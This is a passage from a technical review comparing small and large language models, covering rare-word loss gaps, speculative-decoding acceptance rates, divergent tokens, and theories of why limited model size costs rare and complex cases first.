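The appendix appears to contradict this, but its evidence is about extremely rare strings and has little bearing on ordinary infrequent words. Between 1 billion and about 7 billion parameters, the loss on common words fell by 0.46 nats for Pythia and 0.40 for OLMo-2, while on the 10,000 rarest words it fell by only 0.06 and 0.08. More than 320,000 words belong to neither group, including ordinary but infrequent ones such as *plumber* and *trellis*, the kind that fill the rarest fifth in the study by Oh and colleagues. The appendix also has no figures for the 160-million-parameter model, so it can't resolve the doubts about the top row.

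The measured loss also depends a lot on the choice of word list. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has an average loss of 3.76 nats on common words in the main comparison, but 3.01 in the appendix, which takes its 2,500 common words from a different list. That difference is twice as large as the change from making the model nearly seven times larger.

Extremely rare words can't explain much of the average gap. If they make up one word in 10,000, a gap of 5 nats on each would add only 0.0005 nats to the average, or 0.2% of the difference between the two larger Pythia models. A small average gap is therefore no evidence that a small model predicts these words well.

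A model's design, as well as its size, affects how well it handles rare words. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models of around 150 million parameters on pairs of sentences, one of which used a rare word wrongly. The models had different designs, and half had trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. Accuracy varied much more between designs on rare words than on common ones. When two released models of different sizes come from different developers, their designs may therefore explain part of any gap on rare words.

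### Rare words and common words in hard contexts

Word frequency is only a rough guide to how hard a word is to predict. A rare surname is easy to predict once an article has repeated it, while the choice between two common words, such as *rose* and *fell* in a company report, can be hard because it may depend on figures many pages back.

Wang and colleagues found that models learned tokens later in training if the tokens were rarer or if predicting them took more context. The researchers measured required context as the shortest stretch of preceding text that gave 90% of the performance available from the full passage. The delay kept growing beyond 256 tokens of required context. Models learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages earliest, and those from reasoning problems, question-answering text and code latest. This order of learning within training may not match the order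 in which larger models improve on smaller ones. The study examined frequency and context separately, so models may learn rare tokens late partly because those tokens need more context.

Oh and colleagues compared model sizes more directly by testing eight Pythia models on the rarest fifth of words, giving them only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens before each word. Cutting the context raised the larger models' loss more than the smaller models', so part of the larger models' advantage on rare words came from information further back in the text. The larger models still did better with only nine tokens, so they had also learned stronger associations between nearby words.

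*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that differ in the scale of their starting parameters, not in size. Most of the better model's advantage came from a minority of tokens. The paper sorts tokens into ten equal groups by difficulty and reports the largest gains on moderately to highly difficult tokens, many of which required combining information from the context. Gains were smaller on the hardest tokens, which were typically noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict.

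If size works in the same way, that would explain why predictions of the rarest 10,000 words in Chung and Kim's appendix hardly improved. The gap is large only when a token is hard enough for the small model to miss but predictable enough for the large model to get right. Many extremely rare strings are too unpredictable even for the large model, while *rose* or *fell* in the company report can meet both conditions. A comparison based only on word frequency would class those verbs as easy because they are common.

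## How often a small model picks the same next word

Speculative decoding is a technique for making large models generate text faster. It saves time only when a small model correctly predicts what the large one would write, so it also measures how often the two models would write the same word, which loss comparisons don't show.

A large model normally runs once for every token it generates. In a single run, however, it can also compute its probabilities at several positions of a text that already exists. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by working in rounds:

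1. The small model, called the draft model, generates a few tokens, often about five.
2. The large model runs once and computes its own probabilities at each of those positions.
3. The algorithm checks the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts each token y with probability min(1, p(y)/q(y)), where p is the large model's probability and q is the small model's.
4. At the first rejection, the algorithm discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from max(0, p − q), rescaled to sum to 1. If it accepts every drafted token, it draws one more from the large model's own distribution.

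The finished text has exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone. This is true even with a poor draft model, although a poor one wastes time.

### The acceptance rate as a measure of fidelity

The earlier kettle example shows how often the algorithm accepts a draft.

| Token | Large model, p | Small model, q | Chance of acceptance once drafted | Chance of being both drafted and accepted | Excess, max(0, p − q) |
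|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *stove* | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| *table* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| *floor* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The algorithm accepts 80% of drafts. The other 20% of the time it writes *stove*, the only token with a higher probability under the large model than under the small one. This raises the total probability of *stove* from 0.5 to 0.7, the same as the large model's.

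The same steps give a general formula. The small model drafts y with probability q(y), and the algorithm accepts it with probability min(1, p(y)/q(y)). Multiplying the two gives min(p(y), q(y)), as Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) set out in *Flatter Tokens Are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training*. Adding this up over all tokens gives

acceptance rate = Σ min(p, q) = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

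The second form holds because |p − q| equals p + q − 2 min(p, q) and each distribution sums to 1. The total variation distance, ½ Σ |p − q|, is the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 0.2.

The acceptance rate therefore measures fidelity, and Pinsker's inequality connects it to KL divergence. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, and this also holds when both quantities are averaged over a text. If the loss gap of 0.325 nats between a 1-billion-parameter and a 1-trillion-parameter model equals their KL divergence, then the acceptance rate between them is at least about 60%.

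The acceptance rate could be much higher than the guaranteed minimum if the divergence is concentrated at a few positions. Students A and B from the earlier example both have an average divergence of 0.1 nats, which guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 78%. But student B matches the large model exactly at 98% of positions, so its acceptance rate is at least 98%. If two small models have the same average divergence but one has a much higher acceptance rate, its errors are probably more concentrated.

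### Acceptance rates for drafts of different sizes

Bozorgkhoo and Molybog (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)*, estimated acceptance rates for 130 pairs of models on prompts from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The large models had 13 to 110 billion parameters, and the small ones had 125 million to 4 billion. The estimates ranged from 52% to 79%.

| Large model | OPT, 125 million | OPT, 2.7 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion |
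|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 billion | 60% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| OPT, 66 billion | 71% | 78% | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 60% | 67% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 57% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Qwen1.5, 110 billion | 52% | 60% | 61% | 65% |

The larger OPT draft has about 22 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its acceptance rate is only 7 to 8 percentage points higher. Even the smaller draft reaches 71% with the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, which is about 525 times its size. Acceptance rises with the target's size in the OPT rows and falls in the Qwen2.5 rows, so a larger target isn't always harder to match.

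The differences between the rates in this table are more reliable than the rates themselves. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog inferred each rate from the average number of tokens accepted per round, using a formula that assumes each token is accepted independently. The formula counts the extra token that the large model adds to each round, but their description of the measurement appears to leave it out. If their code also left it out, a true rate of 80% would come out as about 66% with five drafted tokens per round.

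They also fitted a formula to all the pairs:

acceptance rate = 0.642 − 0.0067 × (small model's perplexity) + 0.0130 × (large model's perplexity)

The formula predicts that lowering the small model's perplexity by 10 raises the rate at which the two models pick the same next word by about 7 percentage points. Average loss is a helpful but incomplete guide to how closely the small model matches the large one. The formula explains only 60% of the variation and doesn't account for how similar the two models are. For two identical models with a perplexity of 10, it predicts a rate of 70%, when the true rate is 100%.

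Bozorgkhoo and Molybog conclude that the best draft model is about 200 times smaller than the large model. Their main fit implies a ratio of about 370 for very large targets, although a constant in another fit corresponds to 204. For the specific models they studied, the calculated optimum was about 110 to 300 times smaller. "A few hundred times smaller" is a fair summary, but that size is best for speed, not for matching the large model's predictions. With the 13-billion-parameter OPT model as the target, the 125-million-parameter draft produced 250 tokens in 2.5 seconds. The 2.7-billion-parameter draft took 4.4 seconds, even though the algorithm accepted more of its tokens.

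"Acceptance rate" can also mean the number of tokens accepted per round, as it does in *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, increasing the draft model's pretraining data from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens raised the number only from 5.13 to 5.43. The draft models also take the large model's internal state as input, so the results don't show what a small model can predict on its own.

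Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, reports acceptance rates of only 52% to 57% for a 1.1-billion-parameter draft model and a 7-billion-parameter target. The average includes the small model's second and third choices, because the experiment drafted several alternatives at each position. Chat had the highest acceptance rate and mathematics the lowest, although the large model was most uncertain about chat. Two uncertain models can still overlap well if they spread their probability over the same words.

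### Agreement over long answers

In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) tested whether agreement declines as an answer gets longer. The large model was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its working before giving an answer. It solved 500 mathematics problems, using up to 16,384 tokens on each. The two small models, called drafts, had 1.5 billion parameters each. One was from the same family as the large model, and the other was a general-purpose model from a different family.

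The same-family draft had an acceptance rate of about 92%. The algorithm accepted an average of 3.94 of its five drafted tokens per round, compared with 2.67 for the other draft. The two drafts are the same size, so fidelity depends a great deal on training as well as on size.

Agreement didn't decline over the first 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, the range with enough data to judge. Meng excluded solutions that reached the length limit, because many of them had become repetitive self-checking that was easy for both models to predict. In the remaining solutions, the acceptance rate was 1 percentage point higher in the second half than in the first for the same-family draft model, and 3 points higher for the other draft model. Part of the increase came from a larger share of numbers and operators in the later text.

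Acceptance was at least 93% for numbers and operators, but only 79% for words such as *wait*, *however* and *check*, which often mark a decision to reconsider. For the draft model from the other family, acceptance of these words was 44%. Like *rose* and *fell* in the company report, they are common words that are hard to predict in context. But they make up less than 1% of the text, so they account for only about 2% of all rejections in the same-family pair.

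*Byte Language Models* (2026) found a similar link between agreement and difficulty in models that predict text one byte at a time. Small draft models agreed most often with a 1-billion-parameter model at positions where the larger model's loss was low.

### Why top choices and overlap can differ

Many systems use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. Speculative decoding then accepts a token drafted by the small model only if it matches the large model's top choice, as *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains. The greedy acceptance rate is therefore the top-1 agreement between the two models, and the overlap formula does not apply.

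Either measure can be higher than the other. In the kettle example, top-1 agreement is 100% but the overlap is only 80%. In the earlier near-tie, where the models split two options 51–49 and 49–51, the top choices differ but the overlap is 98%.

Meng also measured how often a token randomly sampled from the small model matched the large model's top choice. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9, which flattens both models' distributions, cut this match rate from 92% to 84%, while the acceptance rate fell only from 93% to 92%. The match rate probably fell because a flatter distribution makes the small model draw its own top choice less often. Even two identical models would match only 60% of the time by this measure if each gave its top token a 60% probability. Meng attributes the drop to changed rankings, but temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens.

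Averaged over many positions, overlap and top-1 agreement are often close. Felicio compared 20 smaller or older draft models with larger ones on school mathematics problems. The average total variation distance predicted how often the top choices differed, with an average relative error of 3.6%. When two words are nearly tied, a small difference in probabilities can change the top choice while barely reducing overlap. When both models confidently choose the same word, differences in their probabilities reduce overlap without adding disagreements. These two effects can largely cancel, so a user can estimate one average from the other on similar text, but a high overlap does not guarantee that the top choices match at a particular position.

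### Which differences change the meaning

Some disagreements are harmless, such as *let us* instead of *let's*. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, separated these from differences that matter. They used two reasoning models, with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its much larger R1 model.

The large model, with 32 billion parameters, answered about 2,000 questions, producing 7.6 million tokens. At each position, the researchers gave the small model the large model's text up to that point and recorded its top choice for the next token. Where that choice differed from the large model's token, the large model finished the sentence from the small model's token. A third model, with 72 billion parameters, compared this sentence with the original and judged whether the change affected its meaning, logic or conclusion. If it did, Fu and colleagues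 call the token "divergent".

| Type of question | Tokens | Different top choice | Divergent | Divergent share of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9 million | 6.8% | 2.8% | 42% |
| Code | 3.2 million | 10.3% | 4.7% | 46% |
| Question answering | 1.4 million | 20.2% | 9.7% | 48% |
| All | 7.6 million | 10.8% | 4.9% | 46% |

More than half of the differences were harmless. The divergence rate for question answering was more than three times the rate for mathematics. This doesn't show that missing facts were the cause, since harmless differences were also far more common in question answering, perhaps because there were more acceptable ways to continue the text. Divergent tokens were more likely to be rare. The small model's uncertainty (the entropy of its prediction) was on average 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as at others, so high uncertainty gave some warning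 of its errors.

These rates probably understate the differences between unrelated models, because both models learned from the same teacher. In Meng's experiment, changing only the draft model's family reduced the number of accepted tokens by about a third. The 32-billion-parameter model is also only about 21 times larger than the small one.

The models' final results differed much more than their next-token choices. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the large model solved 57% of problems and the small one 12%. Fu and colleagues report that the final answers differed on 45% of problems, which equals the difference between those scores. That is the minimum possible, and the true figure is higher if the models gave different wrong answers to some problems or if the small model solved any that the large one missed.

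They then tested how much a few corrections would help. They trained a small network to predict, from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output, which of its tokens were likely to be divergent. The 1.5-billion-parameter model generated the answer, and the large model replaced the tokens that the network flagged, about 13% of the total.

| Test | Small model alone | Small model with corrections | Large model alone |
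|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 12% | 55% | 57% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9% | 39% | 45% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8% | 44% | 46% |

The AIME score depended on which tokens the large model supplied. When the researchers trained the network to flag every difference, including harmless ones, the large model supplied slightly more tokens, but the score was only 40%.

In a smaller test on 17 AIME problems that the large model had solved, the large model corrected only the small model's tokens that the full comparison procedure labelled divergent. The combination solved 16 of the problems, with the large model supplying about 3% of the tokens. The paper attributes the 3% to the small model, apparently by mistake, since the procedure sends only divergent tokens to the large one. The procedure saves no computation because it runs the large model at every step, but the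 result shows that the 13% figure partly reflects how hard it is to find the right tokens with little computation.

Most of the difference in test scores therefore depended on a small fraction of token choices. The small model did not necessarily have 87% or 97% of the large model's ability, because one corrected token can introduce a new plan that the small model then follows for many sentences. Some of the gain may also come from helping the small model finish its answers. Its score of 8% on GPQA is well below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, and its answers averaged about 28,000 tokens against a limit of 32,000, so many probably hit the limit before finishing.

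### How small differences add up

If each token independently had a 4.9% chance of being divergent, a 100-token passage would have about a 0.7% chance (0.951^100) of containing no divergent tokens. Almost every paragraph of that length would then contain a meaningful difference.

The real chance is higher because divergent tokens cluster. They cluster partly because some kinds of text are harder than others. Applying the same calculation to each type of question gives 5.8% for mathematics, 0.8% for code and 0.004% for question answering. Weighted by the amount of text, these average 2.6%, almost four times the original estimate, even though the calculation still assumes that tokens diverge independently within each type.

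Differences also cluster within a single answer. In Fu and colleagues' system, the large model supplied more tokens at the beginning and end of each line of thought than in the middle. Felicio found evidence of clustering in all 43 pairs of draft and target models tested, 23 of which used a compressed copy of the target as the draft. A formula that assumed disagreements were independent overestimated the greedy acceptance rate every time, by about 2 percentage points on average. After a rejection, the next round starts in the same difficult passage, where another rejection is more likely.

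More seriously, these rates apply only when the small model is reading the large model's text. In the *R2R* measurements, the small model went back to the original text after each prediction, so a divergent token never affected the next prediction. Speculative decoding similarly replaces each rejected token before continuing. A small model writing alone must continue from its own mistakes. Meng's finding that agreement doesn't decline over thousands of tokens therefore applies to a small model under constant correction, and may not hold for one writing a long answer unaided.

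*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a stronger reasoning model and found that about 8% of tokens accounted for the main disagreement between them. A few early choices about how to approach a problem could determine the rest of the answer. The stronger model had also received reasoning training, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

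Not every divergence ruins an answer. The 32-billion-parameter model's AIME solutions averaged about 15,000 tokens, which at the mathematics rate would contain more than 400 divergent tokens. If each had an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, the small model would solve fewer than 2% of the problems, but it solved 12%. The small model can sometimes correct a mistake or reach the same answer through different steps, so the per-token rate can't predict how often two models will reach the same final answer.

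Compounding errors matter much less when the small model only has to give a probability for one token after a fixed prompt, such as *yes* or *no* in reply to a forecasting question. Both models then receive the same text, so the small model's prediction can't be made worse by its own earlier output.

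## Why limited size costs rare and complex cases first

A small model can't learn every skill that would help it predict its training text, and training favours the skills that lower the average loss most. A skill that helps with only a few tokens in a million, or that takes up many parameters, lowers the loss little for the space it uses. Several theories use this idea to explain why loss falls smoothly with size, and recent experiments have tested it by adding rare tasks to ordinary training text.

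### Smooth loss curves from a long tail of skills

The theories start from the uneven frequencies in language. The best-known pattern is Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as the oldest quantitative law of language.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, showed how such a pattern can produce a smooth learning curve. The learner in his model memorises items and gets one right only if it has seen it before, so its error rate is the chance that the next item is new. If the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the error rate after n examples falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1, a hundred times more examples cut the error rate tenfold. The long tail of rare items keeps progress slow, since the error rate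 would fall exponentially with a fixed number of equally common items.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied similar reasoning to model size. They suppose that predicting text depends on a great many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given one or lacks it. A model with room for n of them learns the n most often needed. If a random token needs the k-th skill with probability p_k, and lacking that skill adds Δ nats, then

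excess loss = Δ × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …)

The remaining loss is the sum of the unlearned tail. When p_k is proportional to k^−(1+α), this sum is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every skill also takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the remaining loss has the same form as the size penalty A/N^α.

With α = 0.35, close to the fitted exponents for model size, the tail shrinks as follows.

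| Skills learned | Share of tokens that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 3.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7% |

On this theory, the loss gap between two models comes entirely from skills that the larger model has learned and the smaller one has not, and each of those skills is rarer than any the smaller model has learned.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset that met their assumptions. It contained 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string had an odd sum. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

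"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" has weaker evidence from real language models. In the Pythia family, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most tokens it improved at several. The paper also groups 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them, assuming that each group reflects one skill. Group sizes fell with rank to the power −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which is wide enough to fit nearly any published size exponent.

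The simplest version of the theory also implies too few skills. A model with 10,000 skills lacks the relevant skill on 3.3% of tokens. Even if it guessed uniformly on those tokens, with a loss of about 10.8 nats on each, its excess loss averaged over all tokens would be 0.36 nats. That equals the whole size penalty of a 1-billion-parameter model under the 2024 constants, so such a model could have at most about 10,000 skills. Yet Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a 410-million-parameter model that recalled about 80% of the facts in 1.28 million invented biographies. Either most tokens depend on several skills at once, as the Pythia results suggest, or skill frequencies don't follow a single power law from the most common skill to the rarest.

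### Why memorising a single example can pay off

If much of what a large model adds is rare, some of it may depend on very few training examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a good learner has to memorise such examples. A learner memorises an example, in this sense, if it gets the example right after training on it but probably would have got it wrong without that training.

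Suppose a photo collection includes only one picture of a certain kind of bird. Memorising its label is useless if no such bird appears again, but helps every time if the bird belongs to a rare group that keeps appearing. One picture isn't enough to tell which is the case, so the learner does best by memorising the label either way.

A model that does not memorise can lose a lot of accuracy. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of item whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% when there are ten possible labels. Feldman concludes that anything that limits memorisation, including compressing a model, reduces accuracy, and does so more for less common groups.

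According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments on images and text support the theory, but it is unclear how far it extends to more typical datasets. The proof is about labelling, and predicting text is different because a rare fact may share patterns with common ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples help with more than similar examples, because a model can combine them in new cases.

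### Weak signals from distant words

Links between distant parts of a text, such as those that decide between *rose* and *fell* in the company report, can be hard to learn even when the words are common, because the statistical signal is usually faint. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, used this to predict how fast loss falls with more training text. Their argument has three steps:

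1. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^−β. Random noise in a sample of P tokens shrinks as P^−1/2. A model can therefore detect links up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
2. The uncertainty about the next token that more context could still remove falls as n^−γ when a model uses the last n tokens.
3. Putting the distance from the first step into the second gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

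β and γ can both be measured from the text, so the exponent can be predicted without fitting any constants to the loss curve. For TinyStories, a set of short machine-written stories, γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the loss curves of models trained from scratch. On TinyStories, ten times more text should make the usable distance about 3.7 times longer.

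The experiments show that a scaling exponent can come from links between distant words, even common ones. They can't show what a small model would lose first, because they varied the amount of data, used models large enough that size wasn't a constraint, and reached distances of only a few tens of tokens. A power law in the loss doesn't prove that the data contain one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power-law loss curves for models trained on random walks on graphs, even though the data had no explicit power law.

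### What more data can and can't teach

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, distinguish two reasons why a small model may trail a large one. It may need more training, or it may be unable to catch up however long it trains on the same mix of data.

One way to classify a large model's advantage over a small one is to compare the small model's loss after unlimited training with the large model's loss after training at the most compute-efficient ratio of data to model size. If the small model's eventual loss is lower, the advantage is "learnable via data scaling". If it stays higher by more than a small margin, matching the large model requires "model scaling".

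The 2024 constants give rough proportions for models of 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters, if we count 20 tokens per parameter as ordinary training.

| Model and training | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, ordinary training | 2.530 |
| 1 billion parameters, unlimited data | 2.174 |
| 1 trillion parameters, ordinary training | 1.878 |

More data could close 0.356 nats of the 0.652-nat gap between the first and last rows, but closing the other 0.296 would require a larger model. Huang and colleagues quote a size exponent of 0.46, higher than the 0.34 to 0.35 in the published fits, but their conclusion follows from any formula with a separate size penalty. They acknowledge that power laws may fail with unlimited training, so they use this calculation only as motivation. The calculation also can't identify which cases make up the 0.296 nats.

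### Which features a small model keeps

To find out, they analysed a simple model that they could solve exactly. It learns a mixture of tasks, each of which is to predict some numbers from a list of inputs. Every task depends on several features, which are particular combinations of the inputs. A feature's strength is how much of the task's loss it removes. The model must pass all its information through N internal values, where N is its width.

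Their theorem is that the best model of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = task frequency × feature strength

Suppose a common task makes up 80% of the data and has features of strength 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A simple rare task makes up 10% and has one feature of strength 1. A complex rare task makes up the last 10% and has four features of strength 0.25 each. Multiplying each feature's strength by its task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08 for the common task's features, 0.10 for the simple rare task's feature, and 0.025 for each of the complex rare task's features.

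| Features kept | Loss on common task | Loss on simple rare task | Loss on complex rare task | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rare tasks are equally frequent, but the model learns the simple one at width 3 and doesn't start learning the complex one until width 5. It learns the simple rare task even before the common task's weakest feature. At width 4, the model has achieved 90% of the possible improvement in average loss but hasn't learned any of the complex task.

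Huang and colleagues trained models of different widths on 32 such tasks, and utility predicted each task's loss well. Ten times more training didn't improve a model's performance on tasks it had no room for. In another version of the experiment, the simplest tasks needed two features to cover 90% of their signal and the most complex needed twelve. Utility still predicted which features the models learned, but frequency alone no longer did.

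The theorem assumes that no two tasks share a feature. Real language tasks overlap a great deal, and a rare task built mostly from common skills would take up much less of a small model's capacity than this system implies.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking describes the result of training. Huang and colleagues also studied the training process and found that a small model begins to learn a rare task each time one appears, but then loses what it learned.

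Their simplest example has one artificial neuron and two tasks. The neuron can point towards the common task, towards the rare one or somewhere in between. Each rare example turns it slightly towards the rare task, and each common example turns it back. When the neuron points almost entirely towards the common task, each common example multiplies the rare task's remaining influence by 1 − 2η, where η is the size of a training step. With η = 0.01, 13% of that influence survives 100 common examples, and only 0.004% survives 500. If the rare task appears once every 500 steps, the neuron keeps almost nothing from one rare example to the next. With two neurons, each can specialise in one task.

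In larger systems, how much common tasks change the model's parameters depends on how much of those tasks it has yet to learn. Once a wide model has learned their useful features, common examples barely change its parameters, so it retains what it learned from one rare example until the next rare example. The model can keep a rare feature only if that feature has higher utility than the weakest common feature it would otherwise keep.

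An experiment on the role of forgetting varied the spacing of rare examples without changing their number. The model went up to 1,280 steps without the rare task and then received the missed examples in one batch. Narrow models learned the task briefly but lost it before the next batch, while wide models retained enough to build on. The number of examples alone therefore doesn't explain the results.

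### Planting rare tasks in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in language models. They trained models with the OLMo architecture and 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text containing examples of two artificial tasks.

For each task, the researchers picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a different hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third token follows two of these tokens and indicates whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two, with any hundreds digit dropped. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers put half of them in the training text and tested the models on the other half. A model can reliably answer the test pairs only if it has learned the hidden numbers.

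The frequency of the planted examples ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, the comparison task appeared once every ten batches, each about 4 million tokens, or roughly 5,000 times in a full run.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. Only the larger models learned to add unseen pairs, and only at the higher frequencies. The larger models' internal states also contained more of the hidden structure, such as the order of the 100 tokens in the comparison task.

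One explanation is that large models just need fewer examples, so small ones would catch up later. To check this, the researchers plotted loss on the comparison task against loss on ordinary web text. When each batch contained 10 to 100 examples, the curves for all sizes nearly coincided, so smaller models were learning the task in the same way but more slowly. This resembles Xia and colleagues' finding that small models behave like large ones at earlier stages of training. With one example per batch, the smaller models diverged from the shared curve one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off. Large models' greater efficiency can explain why the curves coincided, but it can't by itself explain why the smaller models stopped improving on the task.

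Levelling off within one training run doesn't prove that a model would never learn the task. The smallest model had plenty of text, 210 billion tokens or about 30,000 per parameter, but with one example of the task per batch, it saw only about 50,000 examples. The researchers list heavily overtrained models among the cases they didn't test.

Here too, loss on the task was higher when the same number of planted examples were grouped into batches spaced further apart (every 10th, 20th, 50th or 100th batch).

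They also measured gradients, which are the directions in which training on a batch of text would change a model's parameters, but only for the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They scored how similar these gradients were to the direction that would best teach the task, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means unrelated.

| Model | Similarity of the rest of the batch to the task direction |
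|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

Ordinary text had almost no effect on the task in the larger model, but its effect in the smaller one varied widely from batch to batch, as the interference account predicts. This measurement is weaker evidence of erasure than the spacing experiment, though, because a positive similarity should help the task on average.

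The evidence is stronger for rare cases than for complex ones. The language-model experiments varied frequency systematically but not complexity, which is hard to define for natural tasks. The two planted tasks give only weak evidence about complexity. To study how size affects what models learn internally, the researchers used a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for comparison but 7.8 × 10⁻³ for addition, over 3,000 times higher. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the experiments also can't show what a model with hundreds of billions would learn from one or a few examples.

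### What a small model can hold and what it learns

A small model may have enough capacity for a task and still not learn it from a particular mix of data. In the planted-task experiments, the smaller models learned the comparison task when it appeared often enough in the data. Gu and colleagues showed the same for facts by training a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies.

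When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model recalled almost none of the facts in them, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. When biographies made up a larger share, a model of the same size learned over half of the facts. The first model therefore had enough capacity for those facts, but used it for web text.

Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. If loss on web text falls as M^−α with capacity M, the gain from one more unit of capacity falls as M^−(1+α). Using that unit for a fact instead yields a gain proportional to the fact's frequency. The fact is worth learning only if this gain is larger, so the threshold frequency is also proportional to M^−(1+α). They estimated α at 0.283 from loss on web text, which predicts a threshold exponent of 1.283. They measured 1.152. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times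 rarer. They found a similar threshold when they added exercises on calculating the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to isolated facts.

Raising a fact's frequency can therefore substitute for a larger model. In one experiment, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers deleted 44% of them and repeated the rest more often, the model answered 40% of the questions about the full set. When they deleted only 37.5%, the remaining biographies appeared just below the frequency the model needed to learn them, and accuracy stayed near zero. In another experiment, adding very short restatements of facts about real people roughly tripled how often each fact appeared and increased the number of facts the model learned twentyfold.

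The capacity a small model uses for a rare task is taken from other tasks. In the first of these experiments, simply raising the biographies' share to 30% raised the loss on web text by 0.05 nats and lowered scores on general tests by about 2 percentage points, and the model still learned almost none of the biographies. A developer can teach a small model a chosen rare task by making it frequent in training, but can't do this for every rare task at once. A general-purpose small model's failure at a rare task doesn't by itself show that the task is beyond models of that size.

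### Missing skills or blurred ones

In all of these accounts, a small model leaves some things out. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that it may instead store nearly everything, but less distinctly. A network represents each feature as a direction in a space whose number of dimensions is the network's width. The network can fit in more features than dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, but each feature then interferes slightly with the others.

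In the simplified model, the features a network represents depend on how much training lets them overlap. With little overlap, the network keeps the most common features and drops the rest, and the loss is again the sum over the features it dropped. With heavy overlap, it represents all of them, and the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/width for a broad range of feature frequencies. Four families of released models fit the second case better, since their features overlap heavily and the part of their loss that depends on size falls as width to the power −0.91.

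Token frequencies are also a problem for theories based on omission. They follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, and if skill frequencies did too, the tail formula would predict almost no improvement with model size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) raises this objection to the theory of Michaud and colleagues. The theory can meet the objection only if skills become rare somewhat faster than words do.

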